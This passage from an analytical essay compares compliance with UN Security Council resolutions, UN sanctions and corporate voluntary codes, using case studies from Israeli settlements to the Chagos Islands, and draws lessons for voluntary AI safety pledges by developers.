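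The International Peace Institute's *A New Study on the UN Security Council and Civil Wars* (2010) is the transcript of an event at which Mikulaschek presented the wider dataset, which covers 44 civil wars between 1989 and 2006. The Council passed 617 resolutions on 27 of them and none on the other 17. Mikulaschek's reasons for the lack of resolutions on those 17 included the veto, which had kept the Council away from conflicts on the permanent members' territory or in areas they considered vital. Mikulaschek also said that some wars had little international dimension and that in others a regional organisation took the lead.

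He also reported that 44% of the demands on warring parties only asked them to keep promises they had already made in earlier agreements. These demands are the closest counterpart in the Council's record to an AI pledge, because the parties had already agreed to do what was asked. But a party losing a war may sign an agreement it would otherwise reject, whereas the companies that signed the Seoul commitments were free to decline.

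The event produced no average figure for compliance. For the next phase, Mikulaschek hypothesised that compliance would be less likely in more complex conflicts and more likely when the UN was more committed to the Council's demands. Gert Rosenthal, Guatemala's ambassador to the UN, praised the work but said he was unsure what the analysis proved.

An average would be hard to interpret without the depth ratings. Suppose parties score 3.4 on easy demands and 1.8 on dangerous ones. If the Council makes equal numbers of each, the average is 2.6. If 80% of its demands are easy, the average rises to about 3.1, even though parties comply with each kind of demand no more than before.

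The database is more useful for comparing groups of demands. The coding manual, by Mikulaschek and Perry (2012), in *Understanding Compliance with Security Council Demands*, lists variables that bear directly on the argument about AI:

- whether the wording is mandatory or merely encouraging
- whether the addressee had already agreed to the substance
- whether anyone monitors compliance
- how far the permanent members agree with one another
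- how much effective control a government has
- how strong the state is, by military spending and a general index of national capability

Coders score conduct the same way whether a resolution "decides" or "encourages", so a researcher can test whether compliance is higher when the wording is mandatory. If wording made no difference among demands that require similar changes in behaviour, AI pledges' lack of legal force would matter less. The comparison could still mislead, because the Council may save its strongest language for parties that have already refused.

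A similar comparison could show whether stronger states comply less, and the variable for government control would help to distinguish unwillingness to comply from inability. But the strongest states in this sample are mostly far weaker than the United States or China, so even a clear pattern among countries in civil war would not reliably predict how those two would respond to a demand.

### Compliance before and after winning a Council seat

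Caro-Burnett and Weese (2023), in *UN Security Council Elections as an Incentive for Compliance*, asked whether states comply because they hope to win an elected seat on the Council. They found that countries facing greater demands from Council resolutions were more likely to win a seat. Countries complied in the period leading up to their election, but their compliance fell afterwards.

This fits the enforcement view better than the managerial one. If states complied mainly out of habit or a sense of obligation, a state that had met the Council's demands before its election should have kept meeting them afterwards, but compliance fell once the state had the seat. The UN Charter bars a departing elected member from immediate re-election, so further good conduct could not quickly earn another term. Managerial scholars might answer that a country's circumstances or the demands on it can change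 over the same period.

Caro-Burnett and Weese also found that the Council makes more requests of countries that are due for election to it because they have not served recently. If those countries are unusually willing to comply, the overall compliance rate will be higher than if the Council chose countries at random.

Permanent members do not face election, so this incentive cannot influence them. It could temporarily influence a protected state that wants a seat. For AI, the finding suggests looking at what companies do after they get what they wanted from a pledge. A developer that signs hoping to avoid regulation may keep its pledge while legislators are still deciding, then comply less once the threat has passed.

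Hauenstein and Joshi, in *Replication Data for: Remaining Seized of the Matter*, argue that Council resolutions can quickly support peace after a civil war. They look at whether the parties carry out their peace agreements, which is closer to measuring what a resolution adds to a promise the parties have already made. This matters for the 44% of demands that repeat such promises. However, the study concerns parties emerging from civil war and offers little guidance on states that the Council cannot easily pressure.

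### How often UN sanctions succeed

The Council can back its demands with sanctions, so researchers can test whether penalties make states and armed groups comply. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) presented early results from a project by more than forty scholars and practitioners. Targeted sanctions restrict particular leaders, their supporters or a single sector, rather than the whole economy as a comprehensive embargo does. The consortium divided each country's sanctions into episodes, starting a new episode when the measures or their main purpose changed.

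It judged each episode against up to three aims: coercing the target into changing its conduct, constraining it by cutting off money or weapons, and signalling that it has violated an international norm. Only successful coercion corresponds to compliance. An embargo that leaves a rebel army short of ammunition has constrained it, even if the rebels still ignore all the Council's demands.

The consortium later revised its results downwards. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, report success rates of 10% for coercion and 27% for constraining or signalling. The full database covers 63 episodes in 23 country regimes between 1991 and 2014, according to the Graduate Institute, Geneva's *Targeted Sanctions* page, so reclassifying one episode changes a success rate by at least 1.6 percentage points.

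An earlier count was more favourable. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001), in *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions*, judged five of fourteen UN cases partially effective. Another five were arms embargoes without other sanctions, which had little or no impact. Excluding those, five of the remaining nine cases were partially effective.

| Source | Cases | Measure of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
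| Cortright and colleagues | 14 UN cases | Partial effectiveness | 35% |
| Cortright and colleagues | 9 UN cases, without stand-alone arms embargoes | Partial effectiveness | 55% |
| Targeted Sanctions Consortium, early results | 56 UN episodes | Coercing / constraining / signalling | 13% / 42% / 43% |
| Biersteker and van Bergeijk, on the consortium's later results | UN targeted sanctions | Coercing / constraining / signalling | 10% / 27% / 27% |
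| Biersteker and van Bergeijk, on the Peterson Institute database | Almost 200 cases, including sanctions outside the UN | Achieving policy goals | About 33% |

The 10% and 55% figures differ largely because the groups defined success differently and included different cases. The rate for constraining also fell from 42% to 27%, a large revision within one project. The consortium had described its early figures as preliminary, and the low rate for coercion changed much less.

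The 10% figure covers only sanctions episodes, so it is not a compliance rate for the Council's demands in general. These cases are unusually difficult because the Council usually imposes sanctions when a situation is already dire, often after the target has refused to cooperate. The figure also leaves out threats that succeeded before sanctions were imposed, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them.

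Suppose the Council makes 100 demands. The addressees meet 70 when asked and another 20 when the Council threatens sanctions. It imposes sanctions over the remaining ten, and the addressees then meet one more. In this invented example, sanctions succeed 10% of the time, although addressees meet 91% of the demands. A low success rate for sanctions is therefore compatible with a high rate of compliance overall.

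It is also hard to know what the sanctions themselves achieved. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) reported that the Council had never used them without other measures, and that peace negotiations accompanied them 97% of the time. When a government then signs a peace agreement, researchers have to judge how much the sanctions contributed, which the consortium considered the hardest part of its analysis.

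The consortium's cases include Liberia, Haiti, Somalia, Angola and al-Qaeda, but no permanent member, so they cannot show how a great power would react to UN sanctions. They do complicate the first premise of the argument about AI, that the Council fails because of the power that protects the addressee. Many of these targets were weak, and most of them still did not change their conduct under sanctions. Biersteker and van Bergeijk attribute some of this resistance to what leaders would have lost by complying. Leaders who fear for their lives if they give in, or whose authority rests on an ideology, may accept very high losses from sanctions.

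The evidence is getting old. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) still relied on the 10% and 27% figures. The consortium had judged effectiveness only up to January 2014, so these figures do not cover the later history of the North Korean sanctions or the revival of UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the fourteen sanctions regimes in force in 2023 included an arms embargo, which the consortium had found to be among the least effective measures unless the Council combined it with others.

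In the Peterson Institute data, the success rate of sanctions rises to almost 50% when trade with the country imposing them exceeds 10% of the target's economy. Few countries have that much leverage over stronger addressees such as the United States or China. An AI developer may be more exposed than either, because its home government can often restrict most of its business. For AI pledges, whether that government wants to do so matters more than the success rate of UN sanctions.

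## Case histories of resolutions resisted by powerful states and their allies

The counts of compliance include few powerful states and rarely record why an addressee resisted. Six disputes provide more detail. In four of them, over Israeli settlements, South Asian nuclear weapons, North Korea and Gaza, the addressees rejected or ignored most of what the Council asked. In the other two, over Namibia and the Chagos Islands, a state resisted for years and then gave way, at least in part. All six are well known because somebody resisted, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate of compliance.

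These cases also show why delay needs to be distinguished from refusal. The two look the same in a count taken on any one day, but a state that delays eventually does what the UN asked, while one that refuses rejects the demand and continues what it was doing.

### Israeli settlements

Israel captured the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan in 1967, and Israeli civilians began to settle there soon afterwards. In Resolution 446, of March 1979, the UN Security Council found that the settlements had "no legal validity" and called on Israel not to move its civilians into occupied territory. The United States abstained rather than veto the resolution, which the Center for Israel Education attributes to the Carter administration's deep disagreement with Israeli policy. Israel formally rejected the resolution. In *Resolution 465 (1980)*, the Council unanimously called on Israel to dismantle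 the existing settlements and stop planning new ones, and on other states not to give Israel any help specifically for settlements.

President Carter disowned the American vote two days later. The U.S. State Department's *345. Editorial Note* recounts that American diplomats got a paragraph about Jerusalem removed from the draft and asked for the call to dismantle settlements to be removed too. The other delegations refused, but the US ambassador voted for the text anyway. Carter had believed that every reference to Jerusalem was gone, then learned that six remained. He announced that the vote did not change American policy and that the call to dismantle settlements was "neither proper nor practical".

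In December 2016 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2334 by 14 votes to none, repeating its demand that Israel "immediately and completely cease all settlement activities". The United States abstained; it had vetoed a similar draft in 2011, according to Jewish News' *Anti-settlement resolution passes at UN as America abstains*. The American ambassador said that she would not have let the text pass if it had not also addressed terrorism and incitement, according to the United Nations' *Israel's Settlements Have No Legal Validity, Constitute Flagrant Violation of International Law* (2016). Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council adopts resolution to end illegal Israel settlements* (2016) quotes the Israeli prime minister's office as replying that Israel "will not abide by its terms".

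None of the three resolutions cites Chapter VII, and lawyers disagree about whether they bind Israel by themselves. That dispute matters less than usual because the Council was largely restating a rule in the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, to which Israel is a party. The rule forbids an occupying power from transferring parts of its own civilian population into the territory it occupies.

Israeli governments deny that this rule makes the settlements illegal. They have argued that the West Bank had no lawful sovereign before 1967, since few states recognised Jordan's annexation, and that the convention therefore does not legally apply there. They read the ban on transfers as covering forced movements of people, like those of the Second World War, but not citizens who choose to move. They also cite the Oslo agreements of the 1990s, in which Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization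 left settlements to a final peace negotiation. The International Court of Justice rejected Israel's reading of the convention in 2004. In July 2024 it advised that Israel must stop all new settlement activity and evacuate the settlers.

Resolution 2334 also set up regular monitoring, which many Council demands lack. The Secretary-General reports every three months, and UN staff have tracked housing plans systematically since 2017. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2334 (2016)* (2025), Israeli authorities advanced plans for an average of about 12,815 housing units a year between 2017 and 2022. The figure was about 26,170 in 2024, then rose 81% to about 47,390 in 2025, the highest since tracking began. These totals combine units at different stages of planning, including tenders to builders, so they may count some homes twice and do not measure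 construction.

The figures for the most recent reporting periods are lower than those of mid-2025, but still high by earlier standards.

| Period | Units advanced or approved | Units tendered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September to 2 December 2025 | 6,310 | 460 |
| 3 December 2025 to 13 March 2026 | 6,010 | 5,375 |
| 14 March to 12 June 2026 | 4,750 | 0 |
| 13 June to 18 September 2026 | 8,085 | 2,240 |

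The second row comes from Alakbarov's *Report of the Secretary-General on the Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution* (2026), the third from the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2334 (2016)* (2026), and the last from China Daily's *China calls for action as UN warns of worsening situation in* (2026). These three periods total about 26,500 units in nine and a half months, slightly more than in all of 2024.

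In the summer months alone, the number of units advanced or approved fell by about 60% from a year earlier, when Alakbarov (2025), in *Security Council Briefing 29 September 2025 SCR2334*, reported 20,810. This fall is poor evidence of restraint, because a tender comes late in the process and Israel's Housing Ministry tendered more units in those nine and a half months than in all of 2025. Deeb (2026), in *UN urges renewed commitment to two-state solution amid settlement expansion*, reported that these included 1,234 units over the summer in E1, an area east of Jerusalem. The UN considers building there especially serious because it would separate the northern West Bank from the southern part. On 25 March 2026 the Israeli cabinet also approved 34 settlements, some new and some existing outposts, the most it had approved in a single decision.

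Israel does not claim to be complying slowly. Its ambassador, Danny Danon, told the Council in August 2026 that the settlements "will remain and continue to develop" (Jaffa, 2026, *West Bank settlements ‘not going anywhere,’ Israeli envoy tells UN*). He based the claim on the Jewish people's bond with the land and accused the Council of ignoring Palestinian attacks.

The United States has had the most power to enforce the demand that Israel stop building settlements. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush held back support for $10 billion in loans to Israel over settlement building. He released it the next year after a new Israeli government agreed to restrict new construction, but work continued on thousands of homes already under way. No later administration has applied comparable pressure for long.

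Resolution 2334 also calls on all states to distinguish between Israel and the territories it occupied in 1967, and other governments have begun to act on this. In May 2026 the Dutch cabinet approved a decree banning goods from the settlements, the Irish government approved the text of a similar bill, and the European Union imposed sanctions on four settler organisations. The United Nations credits international advocacy with preventing Israel so far from removing the Palestinian village of Khan al-Ahmar, although an Israeli minister ordered officials in May to begin its demolition. Outside pressure may therefore have changed some Israeli decisions, even though Israel has refused the central demand for more than forty years.

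### Indian and Pakistani nuclear weapons

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed with its own tests later that month. On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172, which did not invoke Chapter VII. Its wording varied from one paragraph to the next:

- It demanded that both countries refrain from further nuclear tests.
- It called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and the ballistic missiles that could carry them, and to stop producing material for bombs.
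- It urged them to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty banning nuclear tests.
- It encouraged other states to prevent exports that could assist either country's nuclear weapons or missile programmes.

Neither India nor Pakistan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither had broken it by building a bomb. India regarded the treaty as discriminatory because it allows only five states, the permanent members of the Council, to keep nuclear weapons. India also cited the threat from China and Pakistan. Pakistan said it could not leave India's tests unanswered.

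The two governments met the demand to stop nuclear testing but ignored most of the others. Neither has announced a test since 1998, but by 2025 independent analysts estimated that each had roughly 170 to 180 warheads. Both also continued to develop missiles, and neither joined either treaty.

Even the end of testing is weak evidence that the resolution had an effect. India had announced a voluntary moratorium before the Council voted. Pakistan announced one five days after the vote, but it too had just finished a series of tests and faced American and Japanese economic penalties. For both countries, a pause was a much smaller concession than giving up their weapons would have been.

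The outside pressure did not last. The United States had imposed sanctions under a domestic law that required them after a nuclear test, but it soon began to waive them. It lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and closer ties with India. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced plans for civilian nuclear trade, which Nuclear Suppliers Group rules then prohibited. The group, which coordinates its members' controls on nuclear exports, decides by consensus. In September 2008 it exempted India from the requirement that a buyer open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. All five permanent members of the Security Council belonged to the group, so each accepted the exemption ten years after voting for resolution 1172.

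Supporters of the exemption denied that it contradicted the resolution. The trade covered only civilian facilities under inspection, and India promised in return to separate these from its military ones and to continue its moratorium on testing. Critics answered that imported fuel for power stations would let India use more of its own uranium for bombs. India obtained a benefit that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to reserve for states without nuclear weapons, without meeting the Council's main requests. Its growing value as a partner had made it harder for other governments to pursue those requests. Pakistan received no exemption, although China continued to supply it with reactors.

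### Russia and the sanctions on North Korea

The sanctions on North Korea are a rare case in which a permanent member is among the states that must comply. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Council decided under Chapter VII that the country must abandon its nuclear weapons. It also imposed duties on every other state. By the end of 2017 these included a ban on buying North Korean weapons, a limit of 500,000 barrels a year on refined oil deliveries and an obligation to send North Korean workers home. Russia voted for all of these resolutions, which are about as clearly binding as any the Council has adopted.

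North Korea rejected the Security Council's resolutions, saying that it needed nuclear weapons to deter an American attack. It had carried out six nuclear tests by September 2017. No ally vetoed sanctions against it in those years, and its leaders accepted great economic losses. Its recorded exports to China, its main trading partner, fell by almost 90% in 2018. For a time, China, a permanent member of the Council with close ties to North Korea, carried out much of what the Council had decided, though smuggling continued.

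Russia's interests changed after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It needed ammunition, and North Korea had large stocks. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have tightened sanctions on North Korea. On 28 March 2024 Russia alone vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions since 2009. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

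The sanctions remained in force. Russia said that the panel had lost its objectivity and that the sanctions no longer fitted the situation on the Korean peninsula. It had proposed that the Council review the sanctions every year, but other members would not agree. Western governments replied that Russia wanted to stop the experts from reporting its own violations.

Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up a monitoring team outside the UN. In May 2025 they reported that North Korea had sent Russia as many as nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, and at least 100 ballistic missiles since the trade began. They also reported that Russia had delivered more than a million barrels of refined oil between March and October 2024, over twice the annual limit. The eleven states are opponents of Russia or North Korea, so their report lacks the authority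 of a UN panel on which Russia and China had members. Russia has rejected accusations that it breaches the sanctions and calls its partnership with North Korea lawful, but in April 2025 it acknowledged that North Korean soldiers had fought on its side in its Kursk region.

If the accusations are right, Russia broke clear, binding rules that it had helped to write, and neither a lack of capacity nor vague wording can explain that. Russia voted for the rules when it had little need of North Korean weapons, but in 2022 it came to have much more to lose by obeying them. It then used its veto to remove the official monitor. It could not repeal the sanctions by itself, because repeal needs a new resolution, which other permanent members could veto.

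A developer that signs an AI pledge may likewise find it easy to honour at first and harder later. It has no veto like the one Russia used, but if an outside audit depends on access that the developer grants, withdrawing that access would have much the same effect.

### The demand for a ceasefire in Gaza

The war in Gaza began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The United States vetoed three draft Security Council resolutions on the war before abstaining on resolution 2728, which the other fourteen members voted for on 25 March 2024. The Council demanded an immediate ceasefire for the month of Ramadan, which was already half over, that should lead to a lasting one. In the same paragraph it demanded the immediate and unconditional release of all hostages.

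American officials called the resolution non-binding on the day of the vote. The text used "demands" rather than "decides" and did not mention Chapter VII. China's ambassador, Mozambique's ambassador, speaking for the ten elected members, and UN officials all said that Council resolutions are binding. Whether this one was binding is unclear under the test that the International Court of Justice set out in 1971. Its demand for specific conduct within two weeks suggests that it created a duty. The United States, a permanent member, let the text pass while understanding it as non-binding, which is evidence against a duty, although one member cannot settle a resolution's meaning alone.

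Israel's main objection was that a ceasefire which did not depend on the release of the hostages would help Hamas. It said it would keep fighting until it had destroyed the group and brought the hostages home. Hamas welcomed the resolution but did not release the hostages unconditionally. Ramadan ended on about 9 April without the ceasefire or the hostage release that the resolution demanded. A tally that recorded only Israel's conduct would miss Hamas's part in the failure, much as Zunes's entries on Western Sahara miss part of the failure there.

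The United States supplied many of Israel's weapons and could have made further deliveries conditional on a ceasefire. It called the resolution non-binding, which suggested that it would not treat the resolution as a reason to do so. Qatar and Egypt had some influence over Hamas, though less than the United States had over Israel.

A first long ceasefire began in January 2025 and collapsed in March. Another took effect on 10 October 2025, after Israel, Hamas and mediators signed the first steps of President Trump's plan. Hamas released the last 20 living hostages three days later. According to the Board of Peace's *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2026), the Council endorsed the plan after these events, on 17 November, acknowledged that the parties had accepted it and called on them to carry it out.

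The ceasefire has been incomplete. According to the United Nations, Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 981 Palestinians killed between the start of the ceasefire and mid-June 2026. Israel's prime minister said in May that Israeli forces controlled 60% of the territory, up from 53% when the ceasefire began, and that he had told them to take at least 70%. In September the UN's acting envoy still described the ceasefire as "extremely fragile".

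Treating the October 2025 ceasefire as late compliance with the March 2024 demand would be misleading, because the Council had asked for a pause within days, during an emergency. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 32,000 deaths when the Council voted, and more than 70,000 by early December 2025. The sequence suggests that American pressure and mediation could achieve what a resolution without American backing had not. However, other things had also changed by then, including the military position of Hamas, so Washington cannot be credited with the whole difference.

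### South Africa and Namibia

South Africa took Namibia, then called South West Africa, from Germany during the First World War and governed it under a mandate from the League of Nations. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966. The Security Council called on South Africa to withdraw, and in August 1969 set a deadline of 4 October. When South Africa ignored the deadline, the Council adopted resolution 276 in January 1970, which declared South Africa's presence illegal and called on other states to avoid dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with this finding. France and the United Kingdom abstained.

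South Africa answered that the UN had no power to end the mandate. It also said many inhabitants preferred its rule, and offered to hold a vote that it and the International Court of Justice would supervise jointly. In its 1971 opinion the Court advised that resolution 276 was binding and that South Africa had to leave immediately. South Africa rejected the opinion. The territory had diamonds and uranium, and after Angola's independence in 1975 South African leaders also valued it as a buffer against hostile neighbours.

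The United States, the United Kingdom and France, the Council's Western permanent members, prevented stronger action by together vetoing mandatory measures over Namibia in 1975, 1976 and 1981. They had investments in South Africa, considered it useful in the Cold War and said negotiation would work better than sanctions, though they did not defend its claim to Namibia. They allowed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, but this was mainly a response to South Africa's conduct at home and towards its neighbours.

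From 1977 the same three states, joined by Canada and West Germany, negotiated with South Africa. Their plan for a ceasefire, a phased South African withdrawal and elections under UN supervision became the basis of resolution 435, which the Council adopted in September 1978. South Africa accepted the plan in principle but did not carry it out. That December it held its own election in the territory, although the Council had already declared that election void.

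South Africa thus no longer claimed that it would stay in Namibia for good, but it kept finding reasons to delay leaving. In the early 1980s the United States gave it another by supporting a condition that was not in resolution 435, that South Africa should leave only if Cuban troops left Angola.

By 1988 South Africa was under more pressure to leave Namibia. Its forces had fought a costly and inconclusive campaign against Angolan and Cuban troops. Foreign banks had stopped renewing loans in 1985, American and European sanctions were limiting trade, and protests and armed resistance continued at home. The Soviet Union wanted to reduce its commitments in Africa. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed agreements that combined the Cuban withdrawal with the UN plan. UN forces began to deploy in April 1989, Namibians voted in November, and the country became independent on 21 March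 1990. South Africa kept the port of Walvis Bay until 1994.

Namibia became independent twenty years after resolution 276 and more than eleven years after resolution 435. Under the civil-war dataset's two-year limit, this history would count as a long series of failures.

The resolutions probably had some effect. By declaring South Africa's presence illegal, the Council discouraged other states from recognising the governments that South Africa set up in the territory. The negotiators of 1988 also had a draft settlement to work from and a plan for a UN mission to carry it out. But the timing of South Africa's withdrawal follows the war and the country's finances much more closely than any new demand from the Council. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the UN shaped how South Africa left and that other pressures largely determined the timing.

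### The Chagos Islands

The Chagos dispute involves a permanent member and non-binding texts, which makes it the closest of the six cases to an AI declaration. In 1965 the United Kingdom separated the islands, in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius, which became independent three years later. Britain then removed the whole population, some 1,500 to 2,000 people, to make way for an American military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia.

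In February 2019 the International Court of Justice found, in an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly, that the United Kingdom had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and had to end its administration of the Chagos Islands "as rapidly as possible". In May the Assembly voted 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions, to demand that Britain withdraw within six months. Neither the opinion nor the resolution was legally binding, although Mauritius argued that the underlying duty to decolonise was binding in its own right.

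The British government let the deadline pass. It said that it had no doubt about its sovereignty and that the Court should not have used an advisory opinion to deal with a dispute between two states. It also said that the base protected people in Britain and elsewhere, and repeated an old promise to hand over the islands when it no longer needed them for defence. The United States supported Britain, and either country could have vetoed sanctions in the Security Council.

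Other institutions nonetheless began to treat the opinion as settling the matter. In 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on the opinion to accept Mauritius as the state entitled to negotiate a sea boundary with the Maldives. The judgment bound only those two states, but it suggested how a later case might go. The Universal Postal Union, which runs the international mail system, stopped recognising stamps from the British territory.

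Britain opened negotiations in November 2022, three years after the Assembly's deadline, and signed a treaty with Mauritius on 22 May 2025. The treaty would give Mauritius sovereignty over all the islands and let Britain run Diego Garcia for an initial 99 years, at an average cost of about £101 million a year. British ministers said that without a deal they risked a binding judgment that could disrupt the base. Critics thought the ministers exaggerated this risk. Some Chagossians objected that the two governments had decided the islands' future without them, and that the treaty gave them no right to live on Diego Garcia.

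The treaty could not transfer the islands until it entered into force, which required British legislation and ratification by both states. In January 2026 President Trump, whose administration had welcomed the deal, called it an act of "great stupidity". The British government then postponed a House of Lords debate on the bill. In early 2026 the treaty had not entered into force, and Britain still administered the islands.

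The signature therefore counted as uptake, but the transfer required for compliance had not followed. Even a completed transfer would differ from the unconditional withdrawal the Assembly demanded, since Britain would keep control of the base. Britain gave way on formal sovereignty after finding a way to protect the base, which it valued most. The legal opinion probably had some effect, because the government gave legal risk as a reason for the deal, and it is hard to see why Britain would otherwise have agreed to pay to use islands it already held. But the months after January 2026 show that an ally's objection can delay even a deal designed to give up little militarily.

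### What the six cases have in common and where they differ

| Case | Cost of complying | Protection | Clarity of the demand | Time allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli settlements | High: land, and the opposition of settlers | American vetoes and aid | Clear | Immediate | Refused |
| India and Pakistan | Low for tests, high for weapons | No consistent protector, but growing value to major powers | Clear | Immediate | Testing stopped, weapons kept |
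| Russia's duties over North Korea | Low at first, high after 2022 | Russia's own veto | Clear | Continuous | Monitoring ended, breaches alleged |
| Gaza ceasefire | High for Israel and Hamas | The United States, for Israel | Clear conduct, disputed legal force | About two weeks | Missed |
| Namibia | High, until the cost of staying rose | American, British and French vetoes | Clear, with a detailed plan from 1978 | About two months in 1969 | Met after two decades |
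| Chagos Islands | High for the base, lower under the treaty | Britain's own veto and American support | Clear | Six months | Treaty signed in 2025, not in force in early 2026 |

The burden of complying explains more of the variation than any other column. Resolution 1172 offers the clearest comparison, because the same two governments received all its demands on the same day. They met only the least burdensome one. Burden also helps to explain changes over time. Russia's alleged breaches followed an increase in the burden of complying, and South Africa left when staying had become harder to sustain. This pattern is easy to overrate, because observers often infer how burdensome a demand was from whether the state met it. The evidence is stronger where something outside the dispute changed the burden, as the invasion of Ukraine did.

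Protection is present in nearly every row, so it cannot by itself explain why some addressees changed course and others did not. It does explain why the Council imposed no sanctions over the settlements, the Gaza ceasefire or Chagos, and why its only mandatory measure against South Africa in those years was an arms embargo. Protectors also wanted different things. The Western states that shielded South Africa from sanctions wrote the plan for its withdrawal, and the United States helped to arrange the ceasefire that took effect in Gaza in October 2025. An AI developer's home government could likewise be the main obstacle to enforcement or the one actor able to secure compliance, depending on what it wants from the developer.

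Vague wording and weak capacity, the managerial school's explanations for non-compliance, fit these cases poorly. The addressees generally understood what the UN wanted, and they had the capacity to comply. Israel can withhold building permits, for example, and Russia can decline shipments of shells. Time did matter in Namibia, where a withdrawal and an election needed months of preparation, but far less than twenty years. The managerial school's case for detailed plans is stronger, since South Africa and Britain both changed course through negotiated texts that set out who would do what. The details may have made compliance easier, or governments may negotiate details only when they are already considering giving way.

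North Korea defied explicit, binding decisions under Chapter VII, and Russia allegedly did too, while Britain negotiated after an advisory opinion and a recommendation, neither of which was binding. Six chosen cases cannot show that binding texts work no better than non-binding ones, but they do count against the pessimists' simpler claim that a powerful state will ignore a text merely because it has no legal force. However, a court had found that Britain was breaking existing law, and another tribunal had begun to build on that finding. Most AI declarations have no comparable legal duty behind them.

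Every addressee given a fixed deadline missed it. How much a delay matters depends on what was demanded. Namibians still gained their independence, twenty years late, but a ceasefire agreed in October 2025 could not save anyone who had died since the Council demanded one in March 2024. The same is true of AI pledges. A safety framework published six months late can still guide the next model, but a test for severe risks that a developer finishes after releasing a model comes too late to inform that release. If the developer has let users download the model, it cannot recall the copies.

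## The record of other non-binding promises

Britain opposed the General Assembly's demand that it leave the Chagos Islands, whereas governments and companies chose to make their AI promises. Closer precedents include corporate codes of conduct, the communiqués of the G7 and G20 summits, the halt to nuclear testing and the 2015 UN norms for cyberspace. The evidence on corporate codes is the strongest, because researchers can compare companies that joined with thousands that did not.

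### The UN Global Compact

The UN launched the Global Compact in July 2000. Companies that join endorse principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. A company joins by sending a letter of support from its chief executive. It then files a yearly progress report, which the Compact does not verify. Until 2009 the Compact removed members only after four years without a report, and it then cut the limit to two years.

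The Compact's founders deliberately left out enforcement. John Ruggie, who did much to design it, called it a learning forum and hoped that good practices would drive out bad ones through "dialogue, transparency, advocacy and competition". This is close to the managerial view of treaties, so the Compact is a useful test of whether that view holds for companies.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 listed American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 had joined the Compact by the end of 2009. They used analysts' ratings of each company's "strengths" and "concerns". A recycling programme or a written human rights policy counts as a strength, even if it achieves little. Concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and serious disputes over labour standards. Berliner and Prakash treated strengths as cheap to gain and concerns as expensive to remove.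 Earlier research supports this for the environment, where concerns are related to actual pollution and strengths are not.

They then compared how members' ratings changed after joining with how other companies' ratings changed over the same years. Relative to non-members, members gained about 1.1 strengths out of a possible nine, but also about 0.5 concerns out of a possible eleven. Concerns rose in all fourteen versions of the analysis, though two of the results met only a weaker standard of statistical significance.

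It is less clear that joining made companies behave worse. Future members already had more concerns than other companies, and some may have joined because criticism of them was growing. Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for this by matching each member with five non-members of similar size and profits, but two such companies can still face very different levels of criticism. They also used the number of other companies in the same industry that had joined, on the assumption that this influences a company's decision to join but not its conduct. But many companies in an industry may join because the industry is attracting more criticism. With only 42 members, a few companies could also strongly affect the result. The safer conclusion is that the Compact produced no visible improvement in the conduct that was expensive to change.

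Its defenders can also point out that, among the world's largest companies, members are more likely than non-members to have human rights policies and to respond publicly to accusations of abuse. A public response takes little effort, but it gives critics a statement they can check later.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt. Each company set its own targets, much as AI developers set their own risk thresholds under the Seoul commitments. Companies also assessed their own progress, and by the late 1990s the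 association had not expelled any member for falling short.

The best-known evaluation is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. It covers 3,606 American plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, and uses the emissions that plants must report to the federal government, weighted by toxicity. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

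Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about concluding that the programme slowed improvement, but they were more confident that it had not sped it up.

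The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, some of the benefit would appear among non-members, and comparing them with members would understate the programme's effect.

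Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that King and Lenox had not properly accounted for why companies joined. A company that found pollution hard to reduce might join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To separate this effect from the programme's own, they used facts about a company's other plants, such as local regulatory pressure, that might lead the company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study. The result was no more favourable to the programme. In their published analysis of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average.

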